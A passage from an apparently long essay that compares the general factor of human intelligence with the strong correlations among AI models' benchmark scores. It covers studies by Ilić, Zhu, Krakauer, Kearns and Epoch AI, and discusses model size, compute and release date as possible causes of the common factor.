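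Mutualism also suggests that correlations between abilities should strengthen as young children develop. *Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory* (2013) tested this in 5,200 people aged 2½ to 90 and found a slight rise up to about age 10, but most or all of it seemed to come from differences in how many subtests each age group took. Mutualism could still be right, because with slightly stronger links between abilities the model produces only a very brief early rise. The theory is also hard to test because its predictions depend on the strength of those links.

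### A shared bottleneck

Kovacs and Conway's process overlap theory descends from Thomson's theory of a huge pool of equal processes. They propose instead that a limited number of executive processes are used far more often than the rest. These processes keep a goal in mind, hold back wrong responses and direct attention.

In one of their examples, people choose the number that comes next after 2, 4 and 8. The obvious answer is 16, because each number is double the one before, but the options are 9, 12, 14 and 20. To get the right answer, 14, people have to suppress the doubling rule and notice that the gaps could be 2, 4 and 6. A verbal puzzle might require the same suppression, so scores on the two would correlate even though one is about numbers and the other about words.

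In most models of this kind, strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. Kovacs and Conway instead multiply the chances of success in each area. In a simple case with one executive and one verbal demand,

$$P(\text{correct}) = P(\text{executive}) \times P(\text{verbal})$$

Suppose someone has a 50% chance of meeting the executive demand and a 90% chance of meeting the verbal one. They would answer correctly 45% of the time, and perfect verbal knowledge would raise this only to 50%. Weak executive processes therefore lower people's scores on many kinds of tests and hide their particular strengths. This would explain reports that abilities correlate more closely among people with low scores, although van der Maas and colleagues note that studies have not consistently found this.

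Better evidence comes from memory tests. Remembering a list of digits mainly requires storage, but remembering them while checking sums or reading sentences also requires control of attention. Scores on the second kind of test correlate much more closely with reasoning. In experiments by John Duncan and colleagues, people had to follow a rule about which side of a screen to watch. Those who scored more than one standard deviation below average on a fluid intelligence test almost always failed to follow the rule at some point, even though they could repeat it afterwards. People with above-average scores hardly ever failed.

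This supports a special role for executive processes but does not show that they account for all of g. Kovacs and Conway allow for other contributors, including mutualism.

### Two tests that correlate at 0.49

All four theories can produce a positive manifold. They differ in what should happen when somebody improves one ability and leaves the others alone.

Suppose two tests, A and B, each load 0.7 on g, so they correlate at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. A training course then raises everyone's score on A by half a standard deviation. If the gain is confined to the part of the score specific to A, scores on B do not change. If the gain comes through g, then g must have risen by 0.5 / 0.7 = 0.71 standard deviations, and scores on B rise by 0.7 × 0.71 = 0.5 standard deviations, as much as scores on A.

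The correlation is 0.49 before and after the course in both cases, because adding the same amount to everyone's score does not change a correlation, so we cannot use it to tell which case we are in. It does let us predict that untrained people who score half a standard deviation above average on A will score about 0.49 × 0.5 = 0.25 standard deviations above average on B. Expecting the course to raise B by 0.25 would be wrong in both cases.

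Under Thomson's theory, there is a case in which that expectation is right. Let A and B each use 100 processes and share 49, so that they again correlate at 0.49. If the course improves all of A's processes equally, 49% of the improvement also counts towards B. Transfer is then proportional to the correlation. The result is different if the course improves only some of A's processes:

| What the course improves | Gain on A | Gain on B | Correlation |
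|---|---|---|---|
| The part of the score specific to A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.49 |
| g | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.49 |
| All 100 of A's processes equally | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| Only the 49 processes that A shares with B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.49 |
| Only the 51 processes that A does not share with B | 0.5 | 0 | 0.49 |

If n-back practice had equally improved every process the game uses, Thompson and colleagues' players would have gained about one standard deviation on the reasoning test, but they gained nothing. The pooled training studies are consistent with a true gain of at most 0.07 standard deviations. Even with that gain, processes shared with the reasoning test could account for at most about 4% of a two-standard-deviation gain at the game, assuming that the game and the test use equal numbers of processes.

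Thomson's theory could still be right, but it needs an extra assumption to explain why practice does not improve the shared processes. Perhaps people have already exercised these processes all their lives by paying attention and holding things in mind. Almost nobody has practised comparing a letter with the one three places back, however, so most of the early improvement might come from tricks that work only for this game.

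Process overlap theory needs a similar assumption. N-back supposedly draws on executive processes, so if four weeks of practice had strengthened those processes, scores should have risen on many tests, especially for people whose weak executive processes had been limiting their scores. Perhaps practice instead made the game less dependent on those processes. As people get used to a task, it becomes more automatic and requires less control of attention. Kovacs and Conway note that its correlation with fluid intelligence then falls. Learner drivers, for example, have to concentrate on changing gear, and with experience they can do it without thinking, even though their concentration has not improved.

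Researchers could test this explanation by measuring how strongly n-back scores correlate with reasoning before and after practice. The correlation should drop if the game has become automatic, but stay the same if practice has only raised everyone's score by an equal amount.

Mutualism does predict some transfer, but much less than the correlations would suggest. In the simulation with 16 abilities, suppose that one of them rises permanently by one standard deviation. Each of the other 15 gets a direct boost of 0.05, plus a boost from the 14 others that have also risen. If d is their eventual gain, then

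$$d = 0.05 + 14 \times 0.05 \times d$$

which gives d = 0.17. So abilities that correlate at 0.5 pass on only a sixth of a gain. A rise of two standard deviations at n-back would eventually add a third of a standard deviation to reasoning, or five IQ points. That is still more than the training studies allow. But the benefit would build up over years of development, while most studies tested people immediately after training. It would also require the gain to last. If practice lifts an ability without raising its natural limit, the ability drifts back down when the practice stops.

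The links between abilities may also run mostly one way. In 2006, van der Maas and colleagues ran two simulations. In the first, one ability strongly influenced the rest, and in the second, the rest strongly influenced it. That ability had the highest loading on g in both simulations, but improving it would help the others only in the first. They warned that training working memory might therefore fail to raise general intelligence, however closely the two correlate. Two years later, Jaeggi and colleagues reported that n-back practice raised fluid intelligence.

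### Differences between people and changes within one person

Fast typists tend to make fewer mistakes than slow ones, because they have had more practice. But a typist who tries to go faster will usually make more mistakes. The relation between speed and accuracy across people is the reverse of the relation within one person.

Kovacs and Conway draw the same distinction for g. If John is better than most people at vocabulary, he is probably also better than most at rotating shapes in his head, but it does not follow that he uses one general ability for both.

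*Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures* reports a study in which 101 adults in their twenties and early thirties did nine tasks on 100 different days over about six months. The tasks covered perceptual speed, working memory and memory for recent events, each with numbers, words and pictures. The researchers could therefore test whether people who were good at one task were good at the others, and whether a person who had a good day at one task had a good day at the others. A general factor was much less prominent in the day-to-day changes in a person's scores than in the differences between people. The way daily scores on the tasks correlated also varied from person to person.

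Good and bad days may reflect sleep, mood or effort rather than learning, so studies of growing children are closer to the question. In *Beyond Structure and Change*, Demetriou, Spanoudis and colleagues (2026) gave children 30 sessions of attention training between the ages of 5 and 7. As the children developed, each child's abilities changed together much less closely than the correlations across children would suggest. Another of their studies tested children once a year for three years. The children who improved broadly in the first year were not the same ones who did so in the second, yet the pattern of correlations between abilities across the whole group stayed very stable.

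These results make it less surprising that training one ability does not improve the others. Abilities can stay correlated across a group while changing mostly separately within each person. Similarly, tall children tend to have big feet, even though a child's height and feet may grow fastest at different times.

### Could g be real but hard to train?

Mental abilities can correlate because they share causes, and training one need not improve the others if the training doesn't affect those causes. Similarly, people with long legs usually have long arms, because many of the same genes and the same childhood nutrition affect both, but a surgeon can lengthen someone's legs by several centimetres without lengthening the arms. Failed transfer shows that the training did not raise g, but g could still be real, and something else might raise it.

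The training results limit what g can be. If g were the same thing as working-memory capacity, and n-back practice increased that capacity, reasoning would have improved. It did not, so at least one of those claims is false. The second is more likely to be false, because practice improves memory scores mainly on tasks like the one practised, which suggests that it hardly raises capacity. So g might still depend on capacity.

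An intervention that did raise scores broadly would be more informative. Schooling is the best-studied candidate, but in the data that Ritchie and colleagues analysed, its effects were better explained as gains in separate skills than as a gain in g. *We Can Boost IQ* describes an exception, an experiment by the psychologist Kvashchev that used 28 tests and seems to have raised fluid and crystallised intelligence about equally. Such a broad gain would be hard to explain as learning a technique for one kind of test. But it could come from a rise in a single quantity, from training many separate processes at once, or from abilities that improved one another, so researchers would still need to track the order in which the gains appeared to tell the theories apart.

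## Do AI models that score well on one benchmark score well on the rest?

AI models that score well on one benchmark usually score well on the rest. Researchers can study this as Spearman studied schoolchildren, with AI models in place of the pupils and benchmarks in place of the school subjects. In every large set of results they have analysed, nearly all the correlations between benchmarks are positive, and they are usually stronger than those between human mental tests. The studies disagree about how many smaller factors exist alongside the general factor.

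### The first studies

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) compared only 29 models, several of them versions of GPT-3, on 27 tasks from a public test suite called HELM. The correlations between scores on different tasks averaged 0.56, but three factors described them better than one did. Comprehension, such as answering questions about a passage, accounted for 33% of the variance, language modelling (here, predicting the next piece of ordinary text) for 31%, and reasoning, such as solving school mathematics problems, for 17%. Models that developers had trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning and worse at predicting text, so those two abilities did not always rise together.

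The three factors correlated with one another at between 0.22 and 0.51, so there could be a general factor above them, as in Carroll's hierarchy of human abilities. The three-factor model also fitted the data poorly, which Burnell and colleagues had expected because they were using data from 29 AI models to explain 351 correlations.

Ilić (2023) used far more data in *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* and found a single factor. The study covered all 1,232 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. Ilić started with 60 subtests and dropped those on which many models did no better than guessing, leaving about 22. The average correlation between scores on the remaining subtests was 0.84, and one factor accounted for 85% of the variance. An older set of ten language tests, taken by 88 models, gave the same two figures.

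These numbers are less impressive than they look, because all but three of the subtests came from one multiple-choice exam, MMLU. World history and marketing are different subjects, but in both subtests the model picks one of four options, relying mainly on what it has absorbed from text. TruthfulQA, a non-MMLU test of whether models repeat popular falsehoods, had a loading of only 0.57 on the general factor, compared with an average of 0.92. The factor therefore accounted for about a third of the variance in TruthfulQA scores.

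Another worry is that many models on such rankings are near-copies of one another. Ilić and Gignac, in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024), began with 3,862 models and removed the most similar ones until 591 remained. They chose 12 tests to represent four human abilities: reasoning, mathematical knowledge, specialised knowledge, and reading and writing. All the correlations were positive, averaging 0.73 and ranging from 0.35 to 0.99. The general factor accounted for 66% of the variance. The near-copies seem to have made little difference, since two larger samples with looser rules gave very similar results.

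The four abilities did not separate as Ilić and Gignac had expected, and the only narrower factor they found was a mixture of knowledge and reading. But a model with only a general factor also fitted the data badly, scoring 0.81 on a fit index where they required at least 0.95, which suggests that the general factor was dominant but not the only one.

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) shows why the smaller factors matter. The researchers applied principal component analysis to the scores of 77 models on eight benchmarks. The first component was roughly an average of all the scores and accounted for nearly 80% of the variance. The second emphasised mathematics and programming, the third emphasised programming, and the three together accounted for about 97%. The researchers then used components like these to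 predict how well GPT-4 would do at tasks that take many steps, using only results from models weaker than GPT-3.5. The predictions were accurate, and programming ability was especially important to them.

### Newer models

The models in those studies are long out of date. The largest recent analysis, *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026), uses July 2026 results from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs every model through the same tests under the same conditions. Zhu counted a model separately at each setting for how much reasoning it does, which gave 421 entries. Most of the analysis uses the 96 entries that had scores on all 12 benchmarks. The benchmarks are more varied than those in the earlier studies and include graduate-level science questions, research problems in physics, long documents, customer service at a bank, and samples of paid professional work.

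Every pair of benchmarks in Zhu's sample correlated positively, with an average rank correlation of 0.79. A rank correlation compares the order in which two tests place the models, not the gaps between their scores. If one benchmark ranks five models A, B, C, D, E and another ranks them C, A, B, D, E, the rank correlation is 0.70. The benchmarks in Zhu's sample agreed slightly more than that on average.

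The first principal component accounted for 79% of the variance across the 12 benchmarks, as much as 9.5 average benchmarks. In random data of the same size, it would rarely account for more than 1.8 benchmarks' worth. The second component accounted for 0.9 benchmarks' worth, no more than random data could easily produce, so by this test the benchmarks measure one thing.

Zhu got a different answer from a second test, predicting the models' scores on each benchmark from their scores on the other 11. For the four benchmarks that imitate paid work or involve using software tools, a simple average of the other scores explained 77% of the variance, and three factors explained 81%. This small improvement disappeared with a more flexible family of prediction methods, although those methods made worse predictions overall. Still, three factors also predicted scores better than the average did on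 seven of the other eight benchmarks. The average captures most of the differences between the models, and the remaining differences seem to contain some pattern as well as noise.

The number of factors also depends on the rule for counting them. In *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025), Maimon, Cohen and colleagues found eight factors in the scores of 60 models on 44 benchmarks. According to Zhu, they relied partly on a common rule that keeps any factor that explains more variance than one average test. With 44 tests, a handful of similar ones can be enough to produce such a factor. The rule counts small and large factors alike, so finding eight is compatible with one dominant general factor.

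Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance in scores. All ten benchmarks had loadings above 0.76 on that factor. This is not fully independent support for Zhu's result, because the scores came from the same company as Zhu's.

Their more original contribution was to give ten models a set of tests called NeuroCognition, adapted from three that psychologists use on people. One uses matrix puzzles like Raven's. In another, the player searches boxes for hidden tokens and must avoid reopening boxes that cannot contain one. The third is a card-sorting game in which the rule changes without warning. The models' combined scores on these tests correlated at 0.86 with their average scores on 11 standard benchmarks. Ten models is a small sample,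 so the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.97, but it is very probably positive.

The picture version of the matrices did not follow this pattern. Across all ten models, scores on it correlated at only 0.09 with the benchmark average. Among six models, they correlated at 0.87 with scores on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract visual puzzles. In people, matrices like these measure something very close to g, so their weak correlation with the general factor in AI models is striking. But the samples are too small to trust either figure. With ten models, an observed correlation of 0.09 is compatible with a true one of 0.6.

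Difficulty with images may be part of the reason. On the box-searching test, GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when Haznitrama and colleagues added a text description to the picture. People found the picture matrices much easier than the text ones, while the models tended to do better with text. A test that measures reasoning in people can therefore mostly measure the ability to interpret images in a model.

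*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) suggests that the general factor is weakening. Among 19 models scored on five well-known benchmarks, the first component accounted for 90% of the variance. Krakauer then grouped models by release date and analysed four of the benchmarks in each period. The first component's share was 92% for models released from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% for the next six months, and 64% after that, when developers began to train models to reason at length before answering.

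The last group contained only four models, too few to show a trend. With four models, three components always account for all the variance, so the first must account for at least a third even if the benchmarks have nothing in common. Many newer models also scored close to 100% on these older tests, leaving little variation to analyse. Zhu's larger and later sample shows no sign that the general factor has broken up. Krakauer did find one pair of benchmarks, a programming test and a hard test of general knowledge, that were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.04.

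Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared 17 benchmarks two at a time and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, such as mathematics and coding. The gap should be much wider if models had largely separate abilities in these fields.

Some pairs of benchmarks had only five models in common. A correlation of 0.7 among five models is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to nearly 1, so the correlation for a single pair may be very unreliable. The median correlation across all pairs is more reliable.

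### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Because models' scores on different benchmarks are so closely correlated, Epoch AI combines them into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A simple average would not work because models have taken different tests, so a weak model that had taken only easy tests could have a higher average than a strong one that had taken only hard tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version of the index, which used 179 models and 38 benchmarks but only 1,324 scores, fewer than a fifth of the possible combinations. Epoch AI also points out that a good model and an extremely good one may both score 100% on a benchmark, in which case their scores don't show which is better.

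Examiners face a similar problem when students sit different papers, and the index borrows their solution, item response theory. It gives each model m a capability $C_m$. Each benchmark b has a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

This is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100%. When capability equals difficulty, the exponent is zero and the expected score is 50%. The slope determines how sharply scores rise around that point.

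Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of two benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which both have a difficulty of 145.4. The slope is 0.08 for WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI. A model with a capability of 150 is 4.6 points above that difficulty. Multiplying this gap by the slope gives 0.37 for WeirdML and 0.97 for ARC-AGI, which the formula converts to expected scores of 59% and 72%. A model with a capability of 140 would score 39% on WeirdML and about a quarter on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore separates these two models more clearly, but its scores would be less informative about models far above or below them.

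In practice, Epoch has the scores and must estimate capabilities from them. Suppose a new model scores 72% on ARC-AGI and 45% on WeirdML. The first score implies a capability of about 150 and the second about 143, so no single value fits both. The value that minimizes the squared errors is 148.8, for which the formula predicts scores of 67% and 57%. This is closer to the ARC-AGI estimate because ARC-AGI is the steeper benchmark, meaning its scores change more for a given change in capability. The index therefore overstates how well this model does on WeirdML.

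The difficulties and slopes are also unknown, so a computer estimates them together with the capabilities. In the original version, every capability and difficulty began at 0 and every slope at 1, and the program adjusted them until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the real ones. Epoch relies on models that have taken several benchmarks to compare the benchmarks' difficulty. If these models do better on one benchmark than on another, the first is probably easier, and Epoch can then compare a model that took only the first with a model that took only the second.

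The current index uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Its Bayesian method produces a best estimate and a range of plausible values for each model. The formula does not fix the zero point or the size of a unit, so Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Ho and colleagues checked how well a single capability value per model could reproduce the scores. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explained 81% of the variance on average. The errors were partly systematic. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs. Several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images, while Google's Gemini models did better. This suggests different companies' models have somewhat different strengths.

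The index cannot show that models have a single general capability, because its formula assumes one. Ho and colleagues say that this assumption is false and that they made it for simplicity. The method would return one number per model even if the models' skills were completely unrelated. The evidence for a general factor comes from the correlations and the small prediction errors.

Epoch also publishes versions of its index for particular fields. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the mathematics version keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope but estimates a model's capability from mathematics benchmarks alone. A model with 160 in mathematics and 155 overall is better at mathematics than its other results suggest. Epoch had to add 34 cybersecurity benchmarks for the cybersecurity version because the general index included almost none.

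### Is the factor stronger than g?

The table compares the main results for AI models with typical results for people.

| Study | Models | Tests | Typical correlation | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 0.56 | 33%, 31% and 17% (three factors) |
| Ilić | 1,232 | 22 | 0.84 | 85% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 0.73 | 66% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | not given | nearly 80% |
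| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | not given | 75% |
| Epoch AI | varies by pair | 17 | 0.73 (ranks) | not given |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 0.79 (ranks) | 79% |
| Human mental tests | – | – | 0.45–0.50 | 40–50% |

The percentages in the last column depend heavily on how researchers calculate them, so we can't conclude from them that the general factor is nearly twice as strong in AI models as in people. In Zhu's data, the first principal component accounts for 79% of the variance. If we fit three factors instead, the first accounts for about 65% of all the variance, or 74.5% of the variance that the benchmarks share. When Zhu repeated the factor analysis using the same models' ranks instead of their scores, the 74.5% figure rose to 94.5%.

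The number of tests matters too. If p tests all correlate with one another at r, the first principal component's share of the variance is

$$\frac{1 + (p-1)\,r}{p}$$

With a correlation of 0.5, this gives 62.5% for four tests and 54% for 12. Krakauer's figures for four or five benchmarks are therefore a little higher than they would be for a longer list with the same correlations.

Average correlations are fairer to compare, though they also depend on the tests. Ilić and Gignac point out that AI benchmarks are unusually reliable, partly because models do not get tired or bored. The benchmarks they used had a median of 300 questions and a median reliability of 0.97. They estimate that the parts of human intelligence tests have reliabilities of 0.75 to 0.80 in practice. Random error pulls correlations towards zero, so if every human test had a reliability of 0.8, perfectly reliable versions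 would correlate at about 0.56 to 0.63 instead of 0.45 to 0.50. That would close nearly half the gap with the AI models.

The human tests also cover a wider range of abilities. Ilić and Gignac used no spatial tests, and their three measures of specialised knowledge correlated at 0.98 or more, so they were practically the same test. The verbal parts of a standard human intelligence test correlate at 0.55 to 0.60. When Ilić and Gignac looked only at their six shortest tests, the models' average correlation fell to 0.63, which is barely higher. The general factor in their data may therefore have been only slightly stronger than g. Zhu's benchmarks differ more from one another and still correlate at 0.79, which is better evidence that the factor is stronger in AI models.

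The correlation between benchmarks also depends on which models are compared. Among children aged 5 to 15, almost any two mental tests will correlate strongly, because older children do better on both. Some benchmarks cover a similarly wide range of models. One in Epoch's comparison includes models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) argues that the dominant factor in benchmark scores is largely a proxy for model size.

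None of these studies covers all the abilities that matter to the arguments about AI risk. Zhu's 12 benchmarks test knowledge, reasoning, programming, following instructions and using tools, but not persuading people or planning against an opponent. Scores on these benchmarks correlate strongly, so it is reasonable to expect a model that is good at programming to be good at physics problems too. Extending that expectation to persuasion or strategy would require testing many of the same models on those skills.

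## What produces the common factor in benchmark scores?

AI models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others. This could be because the benchmarks all depend on a single ability, or because developers might be improving many separate abilities at once. Differences in the models' size, age and training could also strengthen the correlations, as could the choice of benchmarks.

### Two worlds with the same scores

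Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* contrasts two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one ability determines how well a model does on seemingly unrelated tasks. Developers can only raise that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers have to do unrelated work to improve each one. They do all of that work because customers want models that can do many things.

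The history of AI offers examples of both. DeepMind's AlphaGo played Go better than any human and could do nothing else, as we would expect in the contingent world. When language models first became popular, they looked more like an example of the deep world. Training them to predict ordinary web text made them better than specialised programs at many language tasks.

A version of Spearman's model shows why benchmark scores look alike in both worlds. In the deep world, the score of model m on benchmark b is

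$$x_{mb} = G_m + e_{mb}$$

Here $G_m$, the model's general ability, takes the place of g, and all the loadings are equal. In the contingent world, replace $G_m$ with $B_m$, the budget of the company that built the model. A company with more money, chips and staff can put more into programming, more into mathematics and more into everything else. If V is the variance of the shared term and v is the variance of the specific one, any two benchmarks correlate at

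$$r = \frac{V}{V + v}$$

If the shared term has variance V = 4 and each benchmark's own term has variance v = 1, every pair of benchmark scores has a correlation of 0.8, whether the shared term is an ability or a budget. The two cases give different results only when a developer works on one skill and not the others.

Epoch AI looked for clues in the differences between models that the common factor does not explain. It applied principal components analysis to the scores behind its capabilities index, using benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first component accounted for about half the variance, and its weights on the benchmarks were all positive and fairly similar. This share is well below the 79% Zhu found, but Epoch had to estimate many missing scores, while Zhu's data had no gaps.

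A second component was only just distinguishable from what random data would produce. Models scored high on it if they were good at office tasks, operating a computer and running a factory in a video game, but bad at interpreting images and at very hard mathematics. A colleague of the post's author saw these results and recognised Claude, Anthropic's family of models. The five models that scored highest on this component were all Claude models and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI, so it was named "Claudiness".

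Anthropic had concentrated on models that carry out programming tasks by themselves, and those models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI counts this as slight evidence for the contingent world. The evidence is slight because the component was barely significant and the deep world could allow small differences in style between companies.

### Model size and computing power

Kearns argues that the dominant factor in benchmark scores is mostly a proxy for a model's size, measured by its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. Kearns bases this on the scores of 4,395 publicly available models, with parameter counts from under 1 billion to over 140 billion, on 19 sets of multiple-choice puzzles. The puzzles included detecting sarcasm, keeping track of objects that people swap, and reading a table about penguins.

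Model size explains part of the common factor. Kearns fitted a curve of score against size for each set of puzzles, then correlated the residuals. The average rank correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the first component's share of the variance fell from 62% to 49%. So most of the common factor remained among models of similar size.

Kearns then proposed a "structured capabilities model", in which size affects a few underlying capabilities and these affect the scores:

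$$x_{jm} = \sum_k \lambda_{jk} f_{km} + e_{jm}, \qquad f_{km} = w_k \log n_m + u_{km}$$

The first equation is ordinary factor analysis with several factors, where $f_{km}$ is model m's level of capability k and $\lambda_{jk}$ is the loading of puzzle set j on it. In the second equation, which is new, $n_m$ is the number of parameters, $w_k$ is how strongly capability k rises with size, and $u_{km}$ covers everything else that affects it. Kearns also stretched the score scale near 100% and near the level of random guessing, because scores flatten out at both ends.

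The dominant factor broke up in this model, and Kearns concluded that it had been an illusion produced by size. But a comparison of three of the models in the thesis points to a different explanation:

| Scores | Size included? | Shares of the common variance for the largest factors | Misfit (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 72%, 16% | 0.088 |
| Transformed | No | 41%, 37%, 14% | 0.062 |
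| Transformed | Yes | 41%, 36%, 14% | 0.068 |

Three factors had already replaced the single one before Kearns added model size to the analysis, so the transformation of the scores seems to be responsible for the split. All three also rise with size, strongly enough that we would expect size alone to make them correlate with one another at roughly 0.4 to 0.5, about as strongly as human mental tests do. A general factor could therefore still sit above them, as g does in Carroll's hierarchy.

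Adding size to the statistical model made its absolute fit slightly worse, but improved two indices that weigh how probable a model makes the data against how complex the model is. This confirms that size helps to explain the scores, though the common factor may also reflect other things.

Kearns also compared how well different methods predicted scores. He hid one set of puzzles at a time and estimated each model's capabilities from the other 18. He then used the lowest-scoring 80% of models to learn how those capabilities related to the hidden scores, and predicted the hidden scores of the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.16 for the structured model and 1.47 for principal components, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it came from a single set of puzzles. Predictions from size alone had an average error of 3.56. If the common factor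 were only a proxy for size, size should have predicted the hidden scores about as well as the other methods did.

The number of parameters is an incomplete measure of scale, however, because developers can train a small model on a huge amount of text. Training compute, the total number of calculations in training, depends on both the number of parameters and the amount of text. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam. Ten times as much compute would typically raise a score of 50% to about 69%. Compute explained 32% of the differences in performance across all the models, but 80 to 90% of the performance of the best ones, because the compute used to train the top model grew about 5,000-fold in that time.

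Mertens and colleagues' main analysis covers only one benchmark, but they got similar results with a set of hard mathematics problems. Anything that raises scores on both tests will make them correlate, so compute must be one source of the common factor. The correlation doesn't show whether more compute raises one ability that every task uses or many separate abilities at once. The second possibility would be like fertiliser increasing a farmer's yields of both wheat and potatoes, although neither crop helps the other to grow.

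### Release date

Newer models are usually better at everything, so a sample that covers several years will show strong correlations between benchmarks for that reason alone. Krakauer tried to remove this effect from the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks. He fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time, then measured how far each model was above or below the line. The lines rose by 9 points a year on a general exam and by 34 on competition mathematics. After this adjustment, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. With five benchmarks, that corresponds to a fall in the average correlation from about 0.88 to 0.71.

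Release date therefore accounts for some of the common factor but not most of it. Some of the remaining 77% presumably reflects differences in model size, because Krakauer did not adjust for size and companies often release large and small models in the same month. Kearns adjusted for size but not for date, so neither analysis shows how much of the factor would remain after adjusting for both.

Krakauer thinks the general factor has weakened since early 2024 because developers began to specialise. His lowest figure came from only four models, but his evidence from all five benchmarks is somewhat better. On those benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among seven released in the next six months. Each group covers a short period, so general improvement over time has little effect on these figures.

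Seven models is still a very small sample. The change corresponds to a fall in the average correlation from about 0.9 to 0.7. Chance could easily produce a fall that large for a single pair of benchmarks, and averaging ten pairs reduces the noise only partly because all ten use the same seven models. The later group also had higher average scores, 80% compared with 59%, which left less room for models to differ on the easier tests.

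Krakauer added models one at a time in order of release and recalculated the first component's share of the variance on four benchmarks. The share stayed above 90% throughout, peaking at 95.5% and ending at 93.3%. He reasonably replies that the older models in the pool hide what is happening among the newer ones, but his own permutation tests found no significant second factor in either group of seven models.

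Newer data do not show a collapse either. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected scores for 84 mostly recent models on 133 benchmarks. More than three quarters of the possible scores were missing, but in subsets with no missing scores, the first component accounted for 78 to 90% of the variance. They also predicted the scores of 27 models, using only five scores from each model and data from models released before it. Half of the predictions were within 4.8 points of the actual score. This accuracy would be surprising if the relationships between benchmarks had changed radically.

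Krakauer makes a further claim, that the general factor conceals trade-offs. When he removed it from the five benchmarks, seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. He infers that models gain in one area at the expense of another. But removing a general factor produces negative correlations even when there are no trade-offs. If all the benchmarks have about the same weight, as they did here, each model's remainders add up to roughly zero, just as deviations from an average do. The variance of their sum is then also zero. For p benchmarks whose remainders have equal variance v and an average correlation of $\bar{r}$, this means

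$$pv + p(p-1)v\bar{r} = 0, \quad \text{so} \quad \bar{r} = -\frac{1}{p-1}$$

With five benchmarks, the average correlation has to be −0.25, almost exactly what Krakauer found, so the negative average is not evidence that getting better at one thing makes a model worse at another. The pattern among the pairs may still be informative. For example, competition mathematics and graduate-level science stayed positively correlated, as did school arithmetic and programming.

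### Models are not a random sample

Factor analysis was designed for people, and researchers usually use it to generalise from a sample to a population. Unlike Spearman's schoolchildren, new AI models are built on old ones and designed to beat their scores. Developers also know in advance which tests people will use to judge a new model. Kearns adds that companies may release only the models that did well in internal tests, and that the population of models changes much faster than any human population.

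Family relationships make samples look larger than they are. Many models on public rankings are fine-tuned versions of the same base model. Suppose a ranking has 1,000 models, made up of 20 base models with 50 versions each, and any two versions of the same base correlate at 0.8. A standard formula for clustered samples gives the equivalent number of independent models as

$$\frac{1000}{1 + (50 - 1) \times 0.8} \approx 25$$

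An average based on these models would be about as uncertain as one based on 25 unrelated models. This doesn't necessarily make the common factor look stronger, and removing near-copies from Ilić and Gignac's data changed little. But a sample of thousands can make results look more certain than they are. Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues therefore control for the base model when they look for causal links between a few underlying abilities in *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025).

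The strength of the common factor also depends partly on which systems researchers leave out and on what companies have chosen to build. Nearly all the models in these studies are language models whose developers want them to be good at many things. Adding AlphaGo, a protein-folding program and a few hundred other specialized systems would weaken the factor considerably, without changing anything about the language models.

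### Training data and developers' priorities

Krakauer suggests that the positive correlations could arise because developers train their models on overlapping collections of internet text. Shared data alone cannot produce them, because something that is the same for every model cannot explain why some models score higher than others. But if every developer uses a similar mixture of text, a model that learns more from it will improve in law, chemistry and programming at the same time. If one company trained only on court judgments and another only on computer code, scores in law and programming would no longer rise together.

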